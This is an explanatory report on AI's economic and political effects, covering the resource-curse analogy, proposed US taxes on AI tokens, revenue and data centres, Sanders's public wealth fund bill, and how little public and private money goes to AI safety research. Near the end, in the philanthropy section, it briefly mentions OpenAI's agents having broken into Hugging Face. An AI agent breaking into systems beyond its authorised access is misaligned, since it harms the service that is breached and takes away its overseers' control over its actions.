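Drago and Laine partly agree, and call democracy a likely precondition for breaking the curse. They cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided the damage. They doubt whether votes would keep influencing the government for decades after most people had stopped being useful to it, and write that institutional solutions alone "won't be stable".

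Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, explain how the decline might begin. If AI increases inequality, rich people gain more influence over politicians while everyone else grows more discontented. This weakens democracy and makes it less able to reduce inequality, which rises further. The AI industry's mixed results in the 2026 elections suggest that American politics had not reached that stage. But those voters were also workers, taxpayers and potential soldiers, so the elections could not show how much influence people's votes would give them without those roles.

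### What oil states suggest

Rentier states do not always neglect their citizens. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had been poor countries under a single ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway is another counterexample, though it was already a stable democracy when it found oil.

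In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions prevent a resource curse. The authors replied with historical research on how governments raise money. In nineteenth-century Peru, income from exporting guano (bird droppings used as fertiliser) allowed the government to abolish other taxes and put off building a modern tax system. This supports their claim that a government's source of income shapes what it does. But the comparison between Oman and Equatorial Guinea shows that other influences can lead to opposite results from similar incomes.

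### Sharing to avoid unrest

Eibl and Hertog argue that how much rulers share depends partly on the threats they face. Autocrats who fear a revolt build welfare states to prevent one, as in Oman and most of the other Gulf monarchies. Owners of AI might share their gains for the same reason.

Drago and Laine give three reasons not to rely on fear of revolt to make rulers share. Rulers would have no economic reason to invest in people, so they would do only as much as their fear required. They could also return to repression once the danger passed. And AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolts easier to detect and defeat. Drago and Laine suggest that even Oman's generosity may be a poor guide, because a future ruler with better technology might have less to fear.

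Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that theories of gradual disempowerment treat people as too passive. New technology has often provoked organised resistance, as when English textile workers attacked machines in 1811 and 1812. The workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries to differ. For example, the European Union's stronger social protection may help it absorb job losses.

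Jedlička adds that people may act on what they expect AI to do before it happens. This fits Powell's condition, in which a side fights because it expects to be weaker later. However, Jedlička acknowledges that the English machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect. Resistance will protect workers for longer if they turn it into votes, laws or ownership while they still have power.

### Incentives, coups and abundance

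Another critic, commenting on *The Intelligence Curse*, thought economic incentives were weak and slow, and worried more about the use of AI for coups, propaganda and lobbying. Laine replied that coups and lobbying become easier when people no longer have an important economic role. Sharing income would do little against a sudden coup, so the critic's view suggests giving priority to protecting elections and the army, though that would do little to replace lost wages.

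Drago and Laine think incentives matter most in the long run, though they do not claim that incentives always decide what happens. One of their historical examples is the change from bronze to iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small group of warriors in chariots dominated. Iron allowed rulers to arm large numbers of ordinary people, and both power and wealth became more evenly distributed. This suggests that technology can spread power as well as concentrate it, depending on who can afford it.

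Another reply to the whole argument is that AI could create so much wealth that a small share would be enough. If AI raised tomorrow's total in the two-period example from 100 to 400 and workers could still enforce a tenth, they would receive 40, as they do today. Drago and Laine agree that abundance would help, but they distrust "any arrangement where you have no power". Workers could live well on that 40 but have no way to object if owners later reduced it.

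### Promises of restraint among AI developers

Safety promises can fail for the same reason. Suppose one AI developer is ahead and another is close behind. The follower proposes that whichever company leads should delay its next model for extra safety tests. Each delay costs the leader 20 in sales and gives each company a benefit worth 15, because an accident would harm them both. If each company delays once, each loses 20 and gains 30.

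If the leader delays, the follower takes the lead. The follower has already benefited from its rival's delay, and delaying in turn would mean giving up 20 to gain another 15, so it breaks its promise. A leader that expects this will not delay in the first place. AI companies have already gone back on some voluntary pledges, so this suspicion is reasonable. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the same problem between states, where both may want a guarantee from the rising state but know it will be worthless once that state is dominant.

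The follower could make its promise more believable by depositing 10 with an independent body and agreeing to lose the money if it skips the tests. Breaking the promise would then cost it 10, more than the 5 it would lose by delaying. It has to make the deposit while it is behind and still wants its rival to slow down. The more valuable it is to be ahead, the larger the deposit must be, which could be difficult for a follower with little cash.

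*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe the party making it will follow through. A deposit backing a promise to run safety tests therefore helps only if rivals or inspectors can tell whether the tests took place. The paper also warns that being able to make credible commitments can create new risks. Companies that could bind themselves to safety tests might, for example, use the same methods to fix prices.

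Companies in one country can ask their government to enforce the agreement, but a later government may repeal the law. Powell discusses research by Rui de Figueiredo on political parties that face this problem. A party that expects to be out of office for a long time may lock in a rigid policy, even though it would prefer a flexible one if it could stay in power. Legislators who support AI safety could likewise write detailed testing rules into law to bind their successors, but the tests may no longer suit the models developers build a few years later.

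## Taxes, public shares and dividends compared

Workers who doubt that owners will share AI gains later can use their votes now to demand a tax, a block of shares or a regular payment. American politicians proposed versions of all three in 2026. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the possible taxes by who would pay them, from data-centre operators and chip importers to model developers and the employers who use AI. What a government taxes affects how much it collects, how easily companies can avoid paying and which groups will oppose the tax.

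Governments have their own reason to look for new taxes, because they collect far more from taxing work than from taxing companies. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cited official forecasts that American payroll taxes would raise $1.8 trillion in 2026 and corporate taxes $404 billion. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on AI's economic effects, estimated that job losses could cut tax revenue in rich countries by 15% in the worst case.

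### Taxes on tokens and revenue

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or writes. Developers bill their business customers by the token, so a government could tax token use. It could also tax what companies earn from selling AI.

In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced a bill that combines the two. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a developer would owe 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its AI sales, whichever is larger. Suppose a company sells $100 million of AI services, but its models process tokens worth $200 million at market prices because many people use its chatbot for free. It would owe $4 million, the tax on its tokens, because the tax on its sales would be $3 million. Both rates would rise once unemployment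 passed 5%, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work.

The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration. Casar's office said in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the agency would pay states, cities, non-profits and unions to create jobs in areas such as house building, child care and elder care. The American Federation of Teachers and the main union of state and local government employees support the bill. Some of their members would probably do the new work, which AI companies would fund.

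At current sales the tax would raise little. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion, so a 3% tax would have cost it about $1 billion. Ten companies of that size would together pay about $13 billion a year, less than 1% of what payroll taxes raise. Serena Booth, a computer scientist who backs the bill, accepts this and argues that the tax will raise little unless AI replaces millions of workers, in which case the country will need the money.

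The tax would also do little to slow layoffs. In the layoff-trap example, the tax needed was 36 on each task that AI did for 70. A 3% tax would add only 2.1, which would change an employer's decision only where AI and a worker cost almost the same.

The automatic increase deals with part of the commitment problem. Congress would approve the higher rates while unemployment was low, and companies that wanted to avoid them later would have to get the law changed. The Treasury could still suspend the tax in a national emergency, which might be when displaced workers needed the money most.

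Some people in the industry accept the idea of taxing AI use. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, to be "redistributed in some way". He called it a reasonable solution, though against his own economic interest. The founder of the search company DuckDuckGo said his firm would pay 10% on its token use. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed a tax of a fraction of a cent per unit of data, with the revenue going to a public wealth fund.

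Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned two bills, according to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills* (2026). One would tax AI companies' revenue at rates that rise with its size, and pay for retraining, living costs and health benefits for displaced workers. Companies could not deduct the tax when calculating their income tax. The other would require federal agencies to put employment first in their decisions if unemployment stayed above 5.5% for two quarters. Casar's trigger would change the tax rate instead.

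Companies could avoid part of a badly designed token tax. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, told Bloomberg Government that a token is hard to define. If the tax were a fixed sum per token, a developer could halve what it owes by redesigning its model so that each token covered twice as much text. Casar's bill avoids this by taxing the tokens' value, but officials would then have to estimate the market value of tokens that a company gives away or uses itself.

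Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, create another gap because nobody sells the tokens. Under Casar's bill, a company that runs such a model would pay the tax if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Tax officials would have to prove that the company had used it for that purpose, and the company could say the staff had left for other reasons.

Employers that buy AI would have reason to join developers in opposing the tax, since developers would try to pass it on to them through higher prices. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a research group that generally favours lower taxes, expects consumers to pay in the end.

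### Taxes on data centres and profits

Other proposals would tax the owners of compute. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will chair the Senate's tax-writing committee from January 2027, has drafted a tax on data centres' revenue but has not set a rate. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts wants to base part of a tax on the energy data centres use.

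Who bears such a tax depends on whether compute is scarce. When it is, the data-centre owner in the earlier example charges $5 per chip per hour but would keep running for $2. A 10% tax on revenue would cost the owner 50 cents per chip per hour. Customers already pay as much as they are willing to, so the tax would come out of the owner's rent. If new capacity brought the price close to $2, owners would have to raise prices or build less, and model developers would pay some of the tax.

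A less visible change would end a tax break on equipment. Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits over several years, but current law lets them deduct it all in the first year. At a 21% tax rate, a company that buys $100 million of chips saves $21 million at once instead of, say, $4.2 million a year for five years. The total is the same, so the government is in effect lending the company money. A company that spends more every year can keep postponing the tax. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia would end this tax break for AI data centres, which would raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

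These proposals have Republican allies. Josh Hawley of Missouri wants to exclude data centres from a tax break for investment in poor areas. Bernie Moreno of Ohio proposes a federal tax on data centres equal to any incentive they get from a state or town. Building unions would probably side with data-centre owners, as they did when they defended Virginia's sales-tax exemption.

A profit tax would have raised nothing from Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when it made an operating loss, but a revenue tax would have raised money. Even when AI companies are profitable, their profits may not be enough to compensate the workers whom AI replaces. Jackson and Kanik find that if one company has a monopoly on AI, its profits at first grow more slowly than those workers' losses. A profit tax could compensate them only once AI had become more productive. Until then, the government would also have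 to tax the workers who gain from AI.

The earlier wage example, in which everyone starts on 100, shows how large that tax might be. Replaceable workers end on 55, AI builders on 165 and everyone else on 110. Taking 45 from each AI builder, a tax of about 27%, would bring replaceable workers back to 100 and leave the builders with 120, so nobody would be worse off than before AI. Taking 55, or a third, would put everyone on 110, better off than before. But if the builders include electricians as well as engineers, the tax would fall on members of unions that campaign alongside data-centre owners, and give those unions another reason to do so.

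### The Sanders bill

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It would create a public wealth fund, funded by a tax that companies pay in shares. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or the largest AI models. These include Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

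A company with 100 shares would create 100 new ones and give them to the fund, which would then own half the company. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* uses this example to show that existing shareholders would keep all their shares, but each share would represent half as much of the company. A company with other businesses, such as Amazon with its shops, would first have to split off its AI operations within 90 days. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* doubted that a large technology company could distinguish its AI operations from its other businesses.

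Sanders calls the tax one-time, but whenever a company issued new shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, sells shares to raise $10 billion. The company is then worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private shareholders, who had $50 billion before. In effect, half of the money raised has gone to the fund. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow instead, and young developers that rely on selling shares would find it harder to grow.

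Seven commissioners would run the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by Senate and House leaders, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to one party. Each would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The commission would appoint directors to company boards to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the shareholders' expense.

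#### Whether the dividend adds up

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised a 5% annual dividend of more than $1,000 a person. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion and the United States has slightly fewer than 350 million people. But dividends of that size would use the whole $350 billion, and the bill also lists health care, education, housing and the environment as purposes.

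The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money for payments would come from company dividends, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), but he acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit.

The fund would own half the shares, so companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for it to receive $350 billion. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle paid dividends at a rate of about $49 billion a year in 2026, and half of that would be roughly $70 a person. This estimate is rough because the five companies have large businesses outside AI and the bill would also cover others, such as Nvidia. Still, the five were already spending all the cash from their businesses on capital projects, so a payment near $1,000 a person would require companies to stop much of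 their building or the fund to sell shares.

The dividend would not be automatic either. The bill authorises Congress to spend up to 5% of the fund's value each year, so Congress would have to pass a spending law before anyone received a cheque. A majority could reduce the payments or divide the money differently, as with any other budget.

Sanders's office said the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no investment to lose. But if the shares fell by half, so would the 5%, and programmes that depended on it would need other funding.

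Savers would also bear some of the cost. Suppose a nurse has $15,000 of her pension in the affected companies and their share prices halve. She loses $7,500. Payments of $1,000 a year would replace that in seven and a half years, but payments of $70 a year would not replace it in her lifetime. A neighbour with no shares would gain as soon as payments began. Most of the loss would fall on rich households because shareholding is so concentrated, but opponents would have reason to emphasise losses like the nurse's.

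### Smaller stakes and the shares the government already owns

OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in April 2026, two months before Sanders's bill. The fund would give every citizen, including people who own no shares, a stake in AI-driven growth. OpenAI also suggested that governments consider higher taxes on capital gains and corporate income, and new taxes related to automated labour. It described its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and offered research grants of up to $100,000 for developing them.

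OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government a 5% stake (Abdullahi, July 2026). Sam Altman suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'*. Sanders told the Associated Press that people such as Altman and Trump might hope to "buy off the public" with 5%.

For comparison, the table assumes that each holding pays out 5% of its value a year.

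| Holding | Value | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | About $1,000 |
| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | About $100 |
| The government's existing 9.9% of the chip maker Intel | About $41 billion in October 2026 | About $6 |

A 5% public stake would leave the present owners in control, and may be a cheap way for a company that fears a heavier tax to win over the public. The Sanders bill would give the public half the votes, which matters to people who want to stop a dangerous or job-destroying product as well as share in its profits.

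The government obtained its Intel stake in August 2025 by committing up to $8.9 billion to the company, days after President Trump called for its chief executive to resign. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* reported that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before Intel's shares fell. By then the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them. In December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* took its figure from a count by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Trump has said he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia too, but worried about legal problems such as insider trading.

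Congress did not approve these purchases, and no law directs the profits to citizens. In *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of Cato says that no formal fund exists and that the president cannot create one by executive order. The Intel deal shows that a government can quickly acquire shares in a large technology company. But the government paid for those shares with public money, and a president who can buy them without Congress may also be able to sell them without it. The government is also both shareholder and regulator, which creates further problems.

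### Grants to citizens and how economists rank them

Governments can spend the money on jobs and training, as Casar proposes, or give it directly to everyone. Universal basic income is a regular cash payment with no conditions. Universal basic capital gives each person a right to part of the income from companies' shares. OpenAI's proposal and the Sanders bill both resemble universal basic capital because a fund would hold the shares, but under the Sanders bill Congress would decide each year how to use the income.

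Growiec and colleagues compared how well these policies would limit inequality as AI takes over more work. They ranked universal basic capital first because it changes who owns capital, so people's payments grow as capital grows. A capital tax that funds a basic income can have a similar effect on incomes, but the owners keep the capital and would have a reason to hide their profits and lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than those profits.

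They rank a token tax last because they expect AI software's share of income to shrink and machines' share to grow. Suppose software earns 10 and machines earn 30 of a total income of 100. A 20% tax raises 2 from software or 6 from machines. If total income later rises to 200, with software earning 4 and machines 180, the same tax raises 0.8 from software or 36 from machines. In the short run, the token tax could reduce inequality more than a tax on machines, because even fewer people own AI software than own machines.

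Their ranking also bears on which companies a public fund should own. The Sanders bill would take shares in data-centre and chip companies, where Growiec and colleagues expect the income to end up. A stake limited to model developers could lose its value if developers rent most of their computers. The comparison covers only inequality, not how much each policy would reduce investment or how likely a legislature is to pass it. The long-run result holds only if machines become the bottleneck.

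Growiec and colleagues also say that citizens should not be allowed to sell their basic capital. Otherwise, someone who needed money for rent might sell it cheaply in the first year, and ownership would soon be as concentrated as before. The rule would protect citizens from bad sales, but it would also stop someone from selling an asset worth thousands of dollars to pay a medical bill.

Another proposal would sell permits to build robots and compute, then pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would pay before they built anything, so they would have less chance to avoid payment by hiding profits later. CSIS's *Will the AI Economy Have a Middle Class?* suggests that large cloud companies that want federal permits supply some of their computing capacity cheaply to local schools and small businesses. This would help a start-up in a data-centre town more than a translator who had lost their job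 and wanted an income.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour taxes on consumption during the transition. According to Growiec and colleagues, Korinek and Lockwood argue that a constant tax on spending does not discourage saving. Suppose someone can spend $100 now or invest it and have $110 next year. A 20% tax on spending reduces what the money buys by the same proportion in both years, so waiting still buys 10% more. A 20% tax on investment income would leave $108 next year, so waiting would buy only 8% more.

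Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax alone falls more heavily on them. Paying the revenue out equally would reverse that. Under a 10% tax, a household that spends $30,000 a year pays $3,000, and one that spends $300,000 pays $30,000. If the two split the revenue equally, each receives $16,500, and the poorer household gains $13,500. Lockwood accepted that exemptions for poorer people have little political support. About 170 countries have a value-added tax, but the United States does not.

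Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to fail if AI systems eventually use much of what the economy produces for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more machines. Governments would then have to tax capital directly. They also see universal basic capital as insurance. If AI turns out less profitable than expected, citizens receive little but have probably lost little pay, and if it replaces most workers, the shares become valuable when people need them. People who received shares early would also depend less on heavy taxes later.

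### Moving profits, companies and computers

Critics of the Sanders bill told The Center Square that it would drive AI companies abroad. A company can move its reported profits, its legal home or its computers, and each move weakens different taxes.

Profits are the easiest tax base to move abroad. Suppose a developer earns 100 in profit from American customers. It transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, then pays that subsidiary 80 a year to use the model. With tax rates of 21% at home and 5% abroad, the two companies together pay 8.2 in tax instead of 21, and no staff or chips have to move. Minimum taxes on foreign profits reduce the saving but do not remove it. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that the corporate income tax already works badly when applied to multinationals, and suggested that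 AI companies pay in shares.

Public shares are harder to escape than taxes because the parent company's shareholders also own the subsidiary. If a public fund holds half the parent, it has a claim on half the profit wherever the company reports it. The other owners could still try to move the AI model into a separate company that they control, or keep the profits inside the business and pay no dividends.

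The Sanders bill also tries to stop companies from moving their legal home abroad. Tax officials would still treat a company that moved as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States along with a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to give the public 60% instead of 50%. These rules would not apply to companies founded abroad, so the bill might have more effect on where people start new AI companies than on where existing ones, such as OpenAI, are based.

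Owners cannot move a finished data centre, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that a one-year delay costs the owner 5.5% of a project's value. A country could therefore charge somewhat less than that and remain attractive if its rivals took a year longer to approve a site. Moreno's tax would similarly help states, because they could no longer win a project by offering a larger tax break.

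Growiec and colleagues think that capital taxes and share programmes would work better if countries coordinated them. Without an agreement, governments can tax things that stay in the country, such as land, electricity and sales to their own residents. One proposal they discuss would base each company's contribution to a public fund on its domestic sales. This would suit countries such as France, whose workers may lose jobs to American AI models and whose government cannot compel a company in California to issue shares.

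### What had become law, and whether any of it was for safety

Congress had not passed any of these AI taxes or funds by early December 2026. The House sent Casar's bill to two committees, according to the official U.S. Congress text, and the Senate sent the Sanders bill to its Finance Committee, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026). The measures in force came from the executive branch, which had bought shares and issued a January 2026 rule that gives the Treasury part of the proceeds from certain AI chip sales to China.

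| Measure | Use of the money | Money reserved for safety | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar's token and revenue tax | Public-interest jobs and training | None | No vote |
| Schatz's revenue tax | Retraining and public jobs | None announced | Announced in February |
| Sanders's share tax | Payments to citizens and public services | None | No vote |
| Wyden's data-centre tax | Partly help for displaced workers | None announced | Draft |
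| Jayapal's charter fees | Oversight and testing of AI companies | Yes | Framework, no bill |
| Government share purchases | No fund for citizens | None announced | In force |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Congress can pass tax changes through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Democrats are well short of that. A law would therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes. Limits on data-centre tax breaks have some Republican sponsors, and Trump has shown interest in public shareholding, so those ideas have a better chance than a tax on revenue.

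Wyden will also control which tax proposals his committee considers. He released his draft with the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and its main charge falls on data centres. Supporters of a token tax or a share fund may have to persuade him to add their proposal to the draft.

Sanders argues that public ownership would itself make AI safer, because the commission could vote against dangerous decisions. His summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* lists a commissioner with expertise in AI safety, but the bill requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI. A former AI executive could therefore fill the seat after two years away from the industry.

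The bill would also forbid the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate how they compete. That protects customers from price-fixing, but it could also prevent the commission from making every developer delay a model for safety tests at the same time. Without that coordination, a rival might overtake any company that waited.

Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington has come closest to reserving money for safety. The framework she released in October would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and use their fees to fund an authority that checks compliance and manages government testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years and give a technical safety specialist a board seat. The framework does not define an AI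 company, so it is unclear who would pay the fees and how much testing those fees could support.

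## Who pays for AI safety, and why too little is supplied

Almost none of the money that American politicians proposed to raise from AI in 2026 was for safety. AI companies could fund safety research themselves, and an accident would hurt them too, but each has reason to let its rivals pay for the research.

### A dollar that returns 40 cents

Suppose four companies sell similar models. Each dollar a company spends on shared safety research returns 40 cents to each of the four, because they can all use the results and would all lose customers if one had a serious accident. A company that spends a dollar alone therefore loses 60 cents, while the four together receive $1.60. The research is worth more than it costs, but no company will fund it alone.

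| Companies that pay $1 | Net result for each payer | Net result for each company that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| One | −$0.60 | $0.40 |
| Two | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| Three | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| All four | $0.60 | – |

A company that stops paying is 60 cents better off, however many of the others pay. If three companies paid without the fourth, each would still gain 20 cents, but the fourth would gain $1.20, so each of the three would rather be the one not paying.

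Even an agreement among all four companies would leave some worthwhile research undone, because they would not count the benefits to the public. For example, if each dollar spent on a project returned 20 cents to each company and $2 to everyone else, the companies would together get back only 80 cents per dollar and would turn the project down.

A dominant developer might supply more shared research than four equal competitors, though its customers would probably pay monopoly prices. If one company had most of the market and received $1.10 of the $1.60, it would fund the research alone, and its small rivals would benefit for free. The example shows why companies would spend too little, but it can't be used to estimate the shortfall because nobody knows the real returns.

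### Safety work that pays for itself

Companies pay for a good deal of safety work without encouragement. A developer guards its model's files because a thief could sell them, and it tests whether the model follows instructions because customers leave if it doesn't. If a dollar of this work returns $1.30 to the company, the company has reason to spend it whether or not rivals benefit.

Once a developer publishes a method for detecting whether a model is deceiving its users, every rival can use it, and people who have never bought a model are safer. The developer that paid for the method benefits no more than anyone else, apart from some credit for the discovery.

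A single safety discovery can benefit both the company that makes it and the public. Suppose a company finds that a trick makes its model give advice on building weapons. Fixing its own model protects its sales. Warning its rivals, whose models may have the same flaw, protects everyone, but the company gains little from it and may embarrass itself. A company can therefore spend heavily on safety, fixing many flaws in its own models, and still rarely warn its rivals.

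### What governments spend

Governments can fund the research that companies leave undone. The main American evaluator of advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a current figure of $11 million. The five biggest American investors in AI plan to spend $10 million on capital projects every six minutes or so in 2026.

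Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July that the center would benefit from more money because people who can test models earn far more at private companies. If an experienced tester cost $500,000 a year, $10 million would pay for 20 testers for one year, with nothing left for compute.

The administration asked Congress for $28 million for fiscal 2027. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte of California would write the center into law and authorise $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits the spending, and a separate law must provide the money. On 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the responsible Senate committee was still working on a draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026).

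Obernolte thinks the center needs closer to $100 million a year. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say what the center would need. The senior Democrat on the committee said she would have supported it.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has problems that money alone would not solve. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its research, and had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Test results kept inside the government protect fewer people than published ones, so a larger budget would buy less of the public good than its size implies.

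Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. ABC News puts the American center's budget at about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July, gives a smaller budget gap, with the British institute having almost six times the money and more than three times the staff.

In June 2025 the British government allotted the institute £240 million in a multi-year plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The government added £120 million in October 2026, a 50% increase, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement did not include a timetable for spending the additional money.

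Britain has no major AI developer, so its taxpayers are paying to test other countries' products. Transformer found that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. American users benefited from the fixes to those vulnerabilities without paying for the tests.

Britain gains some influence in return. The companies gain too, because taxpayers pay for a public evaluator that also tests their rivals. This may explain why they have asked governments to spend more. techUK, a trade body for technology companies, had lobbied for the increase and called it "a welcome win" in *Budget Bytes*, and OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give CAISI more money.

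The European Union's AI Office is harder to compare with either body because it also enforces the EU's AI law, so its budget has to cover lawyers and investigators as well as testers.

### What companies disclose

Developers publish much less about their own safety spending, so outsiders mostly see what companies give away. OpenAI, for example, pledged £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British institute. The fund exceeds £27 million with money from Microsoft and others, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

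Donations of model credits are hard to value. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered up to £200 million in credits, which are prepaid use of their models, to a new British laboratory that will look for biological threats. At Anthropic's margin of about 85%, a credit worth £100 might cost it only £15 to honour. The cost is higher when customers want more compute than the company has, because each credit then displaces a sale. The laboratory receives the same service either way, but the £200 million figure may overstate what the donors are giving up.

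### Nvidia's offer to Britain

The largest offer of this kind came from Nvidia, which in October 2026 promised British researchers $250 million over five years for work on the safety and security of AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nvidia said that most of the money would support the wider research community. The rest would go to Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London.

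Nvidia offered $250M of compute, but no cash, for UK AI safety research. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that when Nvidia announced the offer, it still had to choose the cloud providers, technical design and commercial terms. Five days earlier, it had promised four times as much to American science.

The cost to Nvidia depends on those terms. In the data-centre example, compute that cost $2 to run sold for $5. At those prices, $50 million of compute would cost about $20 million to supply. Nvidia's cloud partners will provide the compute using its chips, and the research will use some of its security software, so part of the gift may return to Nvidia as sales.

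The compute could still be valuable to universities, which struggle to pay for it. But they cannot pay salaries with it, and a group that used the compute to find a serious flaw in Nvidia's software would be relying on Nvidia for its machines.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Charitable foundations already pay for some scrutiny of AI companies. Coefficient Giving, a funder set up by Cari Tuna and her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has directed more than $8 billion to good causes since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That total includes global health and animal welfare as well as AI safety.

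One of its grants gave $36 million to Redwood Research, the nonprofit OpenAI brought in to investigate how the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, assuming Anthropic and OpenAI both went public.

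Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. At that price, its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion, not counting the company's plans for a public benefit fund. Much of this money is not yet available, because many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. In October, the Spear's article *How the AI mega-IPOs could reshape philanthropy* quoted an adviser to donors who had seen no hard evidence of billions going to big problems.

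Safety would also have to share the money with other causes. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged a tenth of their wealth through Giving What We Can, an organisation that divides its giving between global health, animal welfare and risks to humanity, including AI. Even a small share could far exceed public budgets. If the co-founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a tenth of that went to AI safety, researchers would receive $560 million a year, 56 times CAISI's budget.

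If the shares halved in value, that sum would fall to $280 million, and research groups that had hired staff based on the higher figure would have to lay off many of them. Stan compared independent scrutiny of AI to a derivative, a financial contract whose value depends on the price of something else. The worst time for a fall would be after a serious AI accident, when investors would sell and governments would need more investigators.

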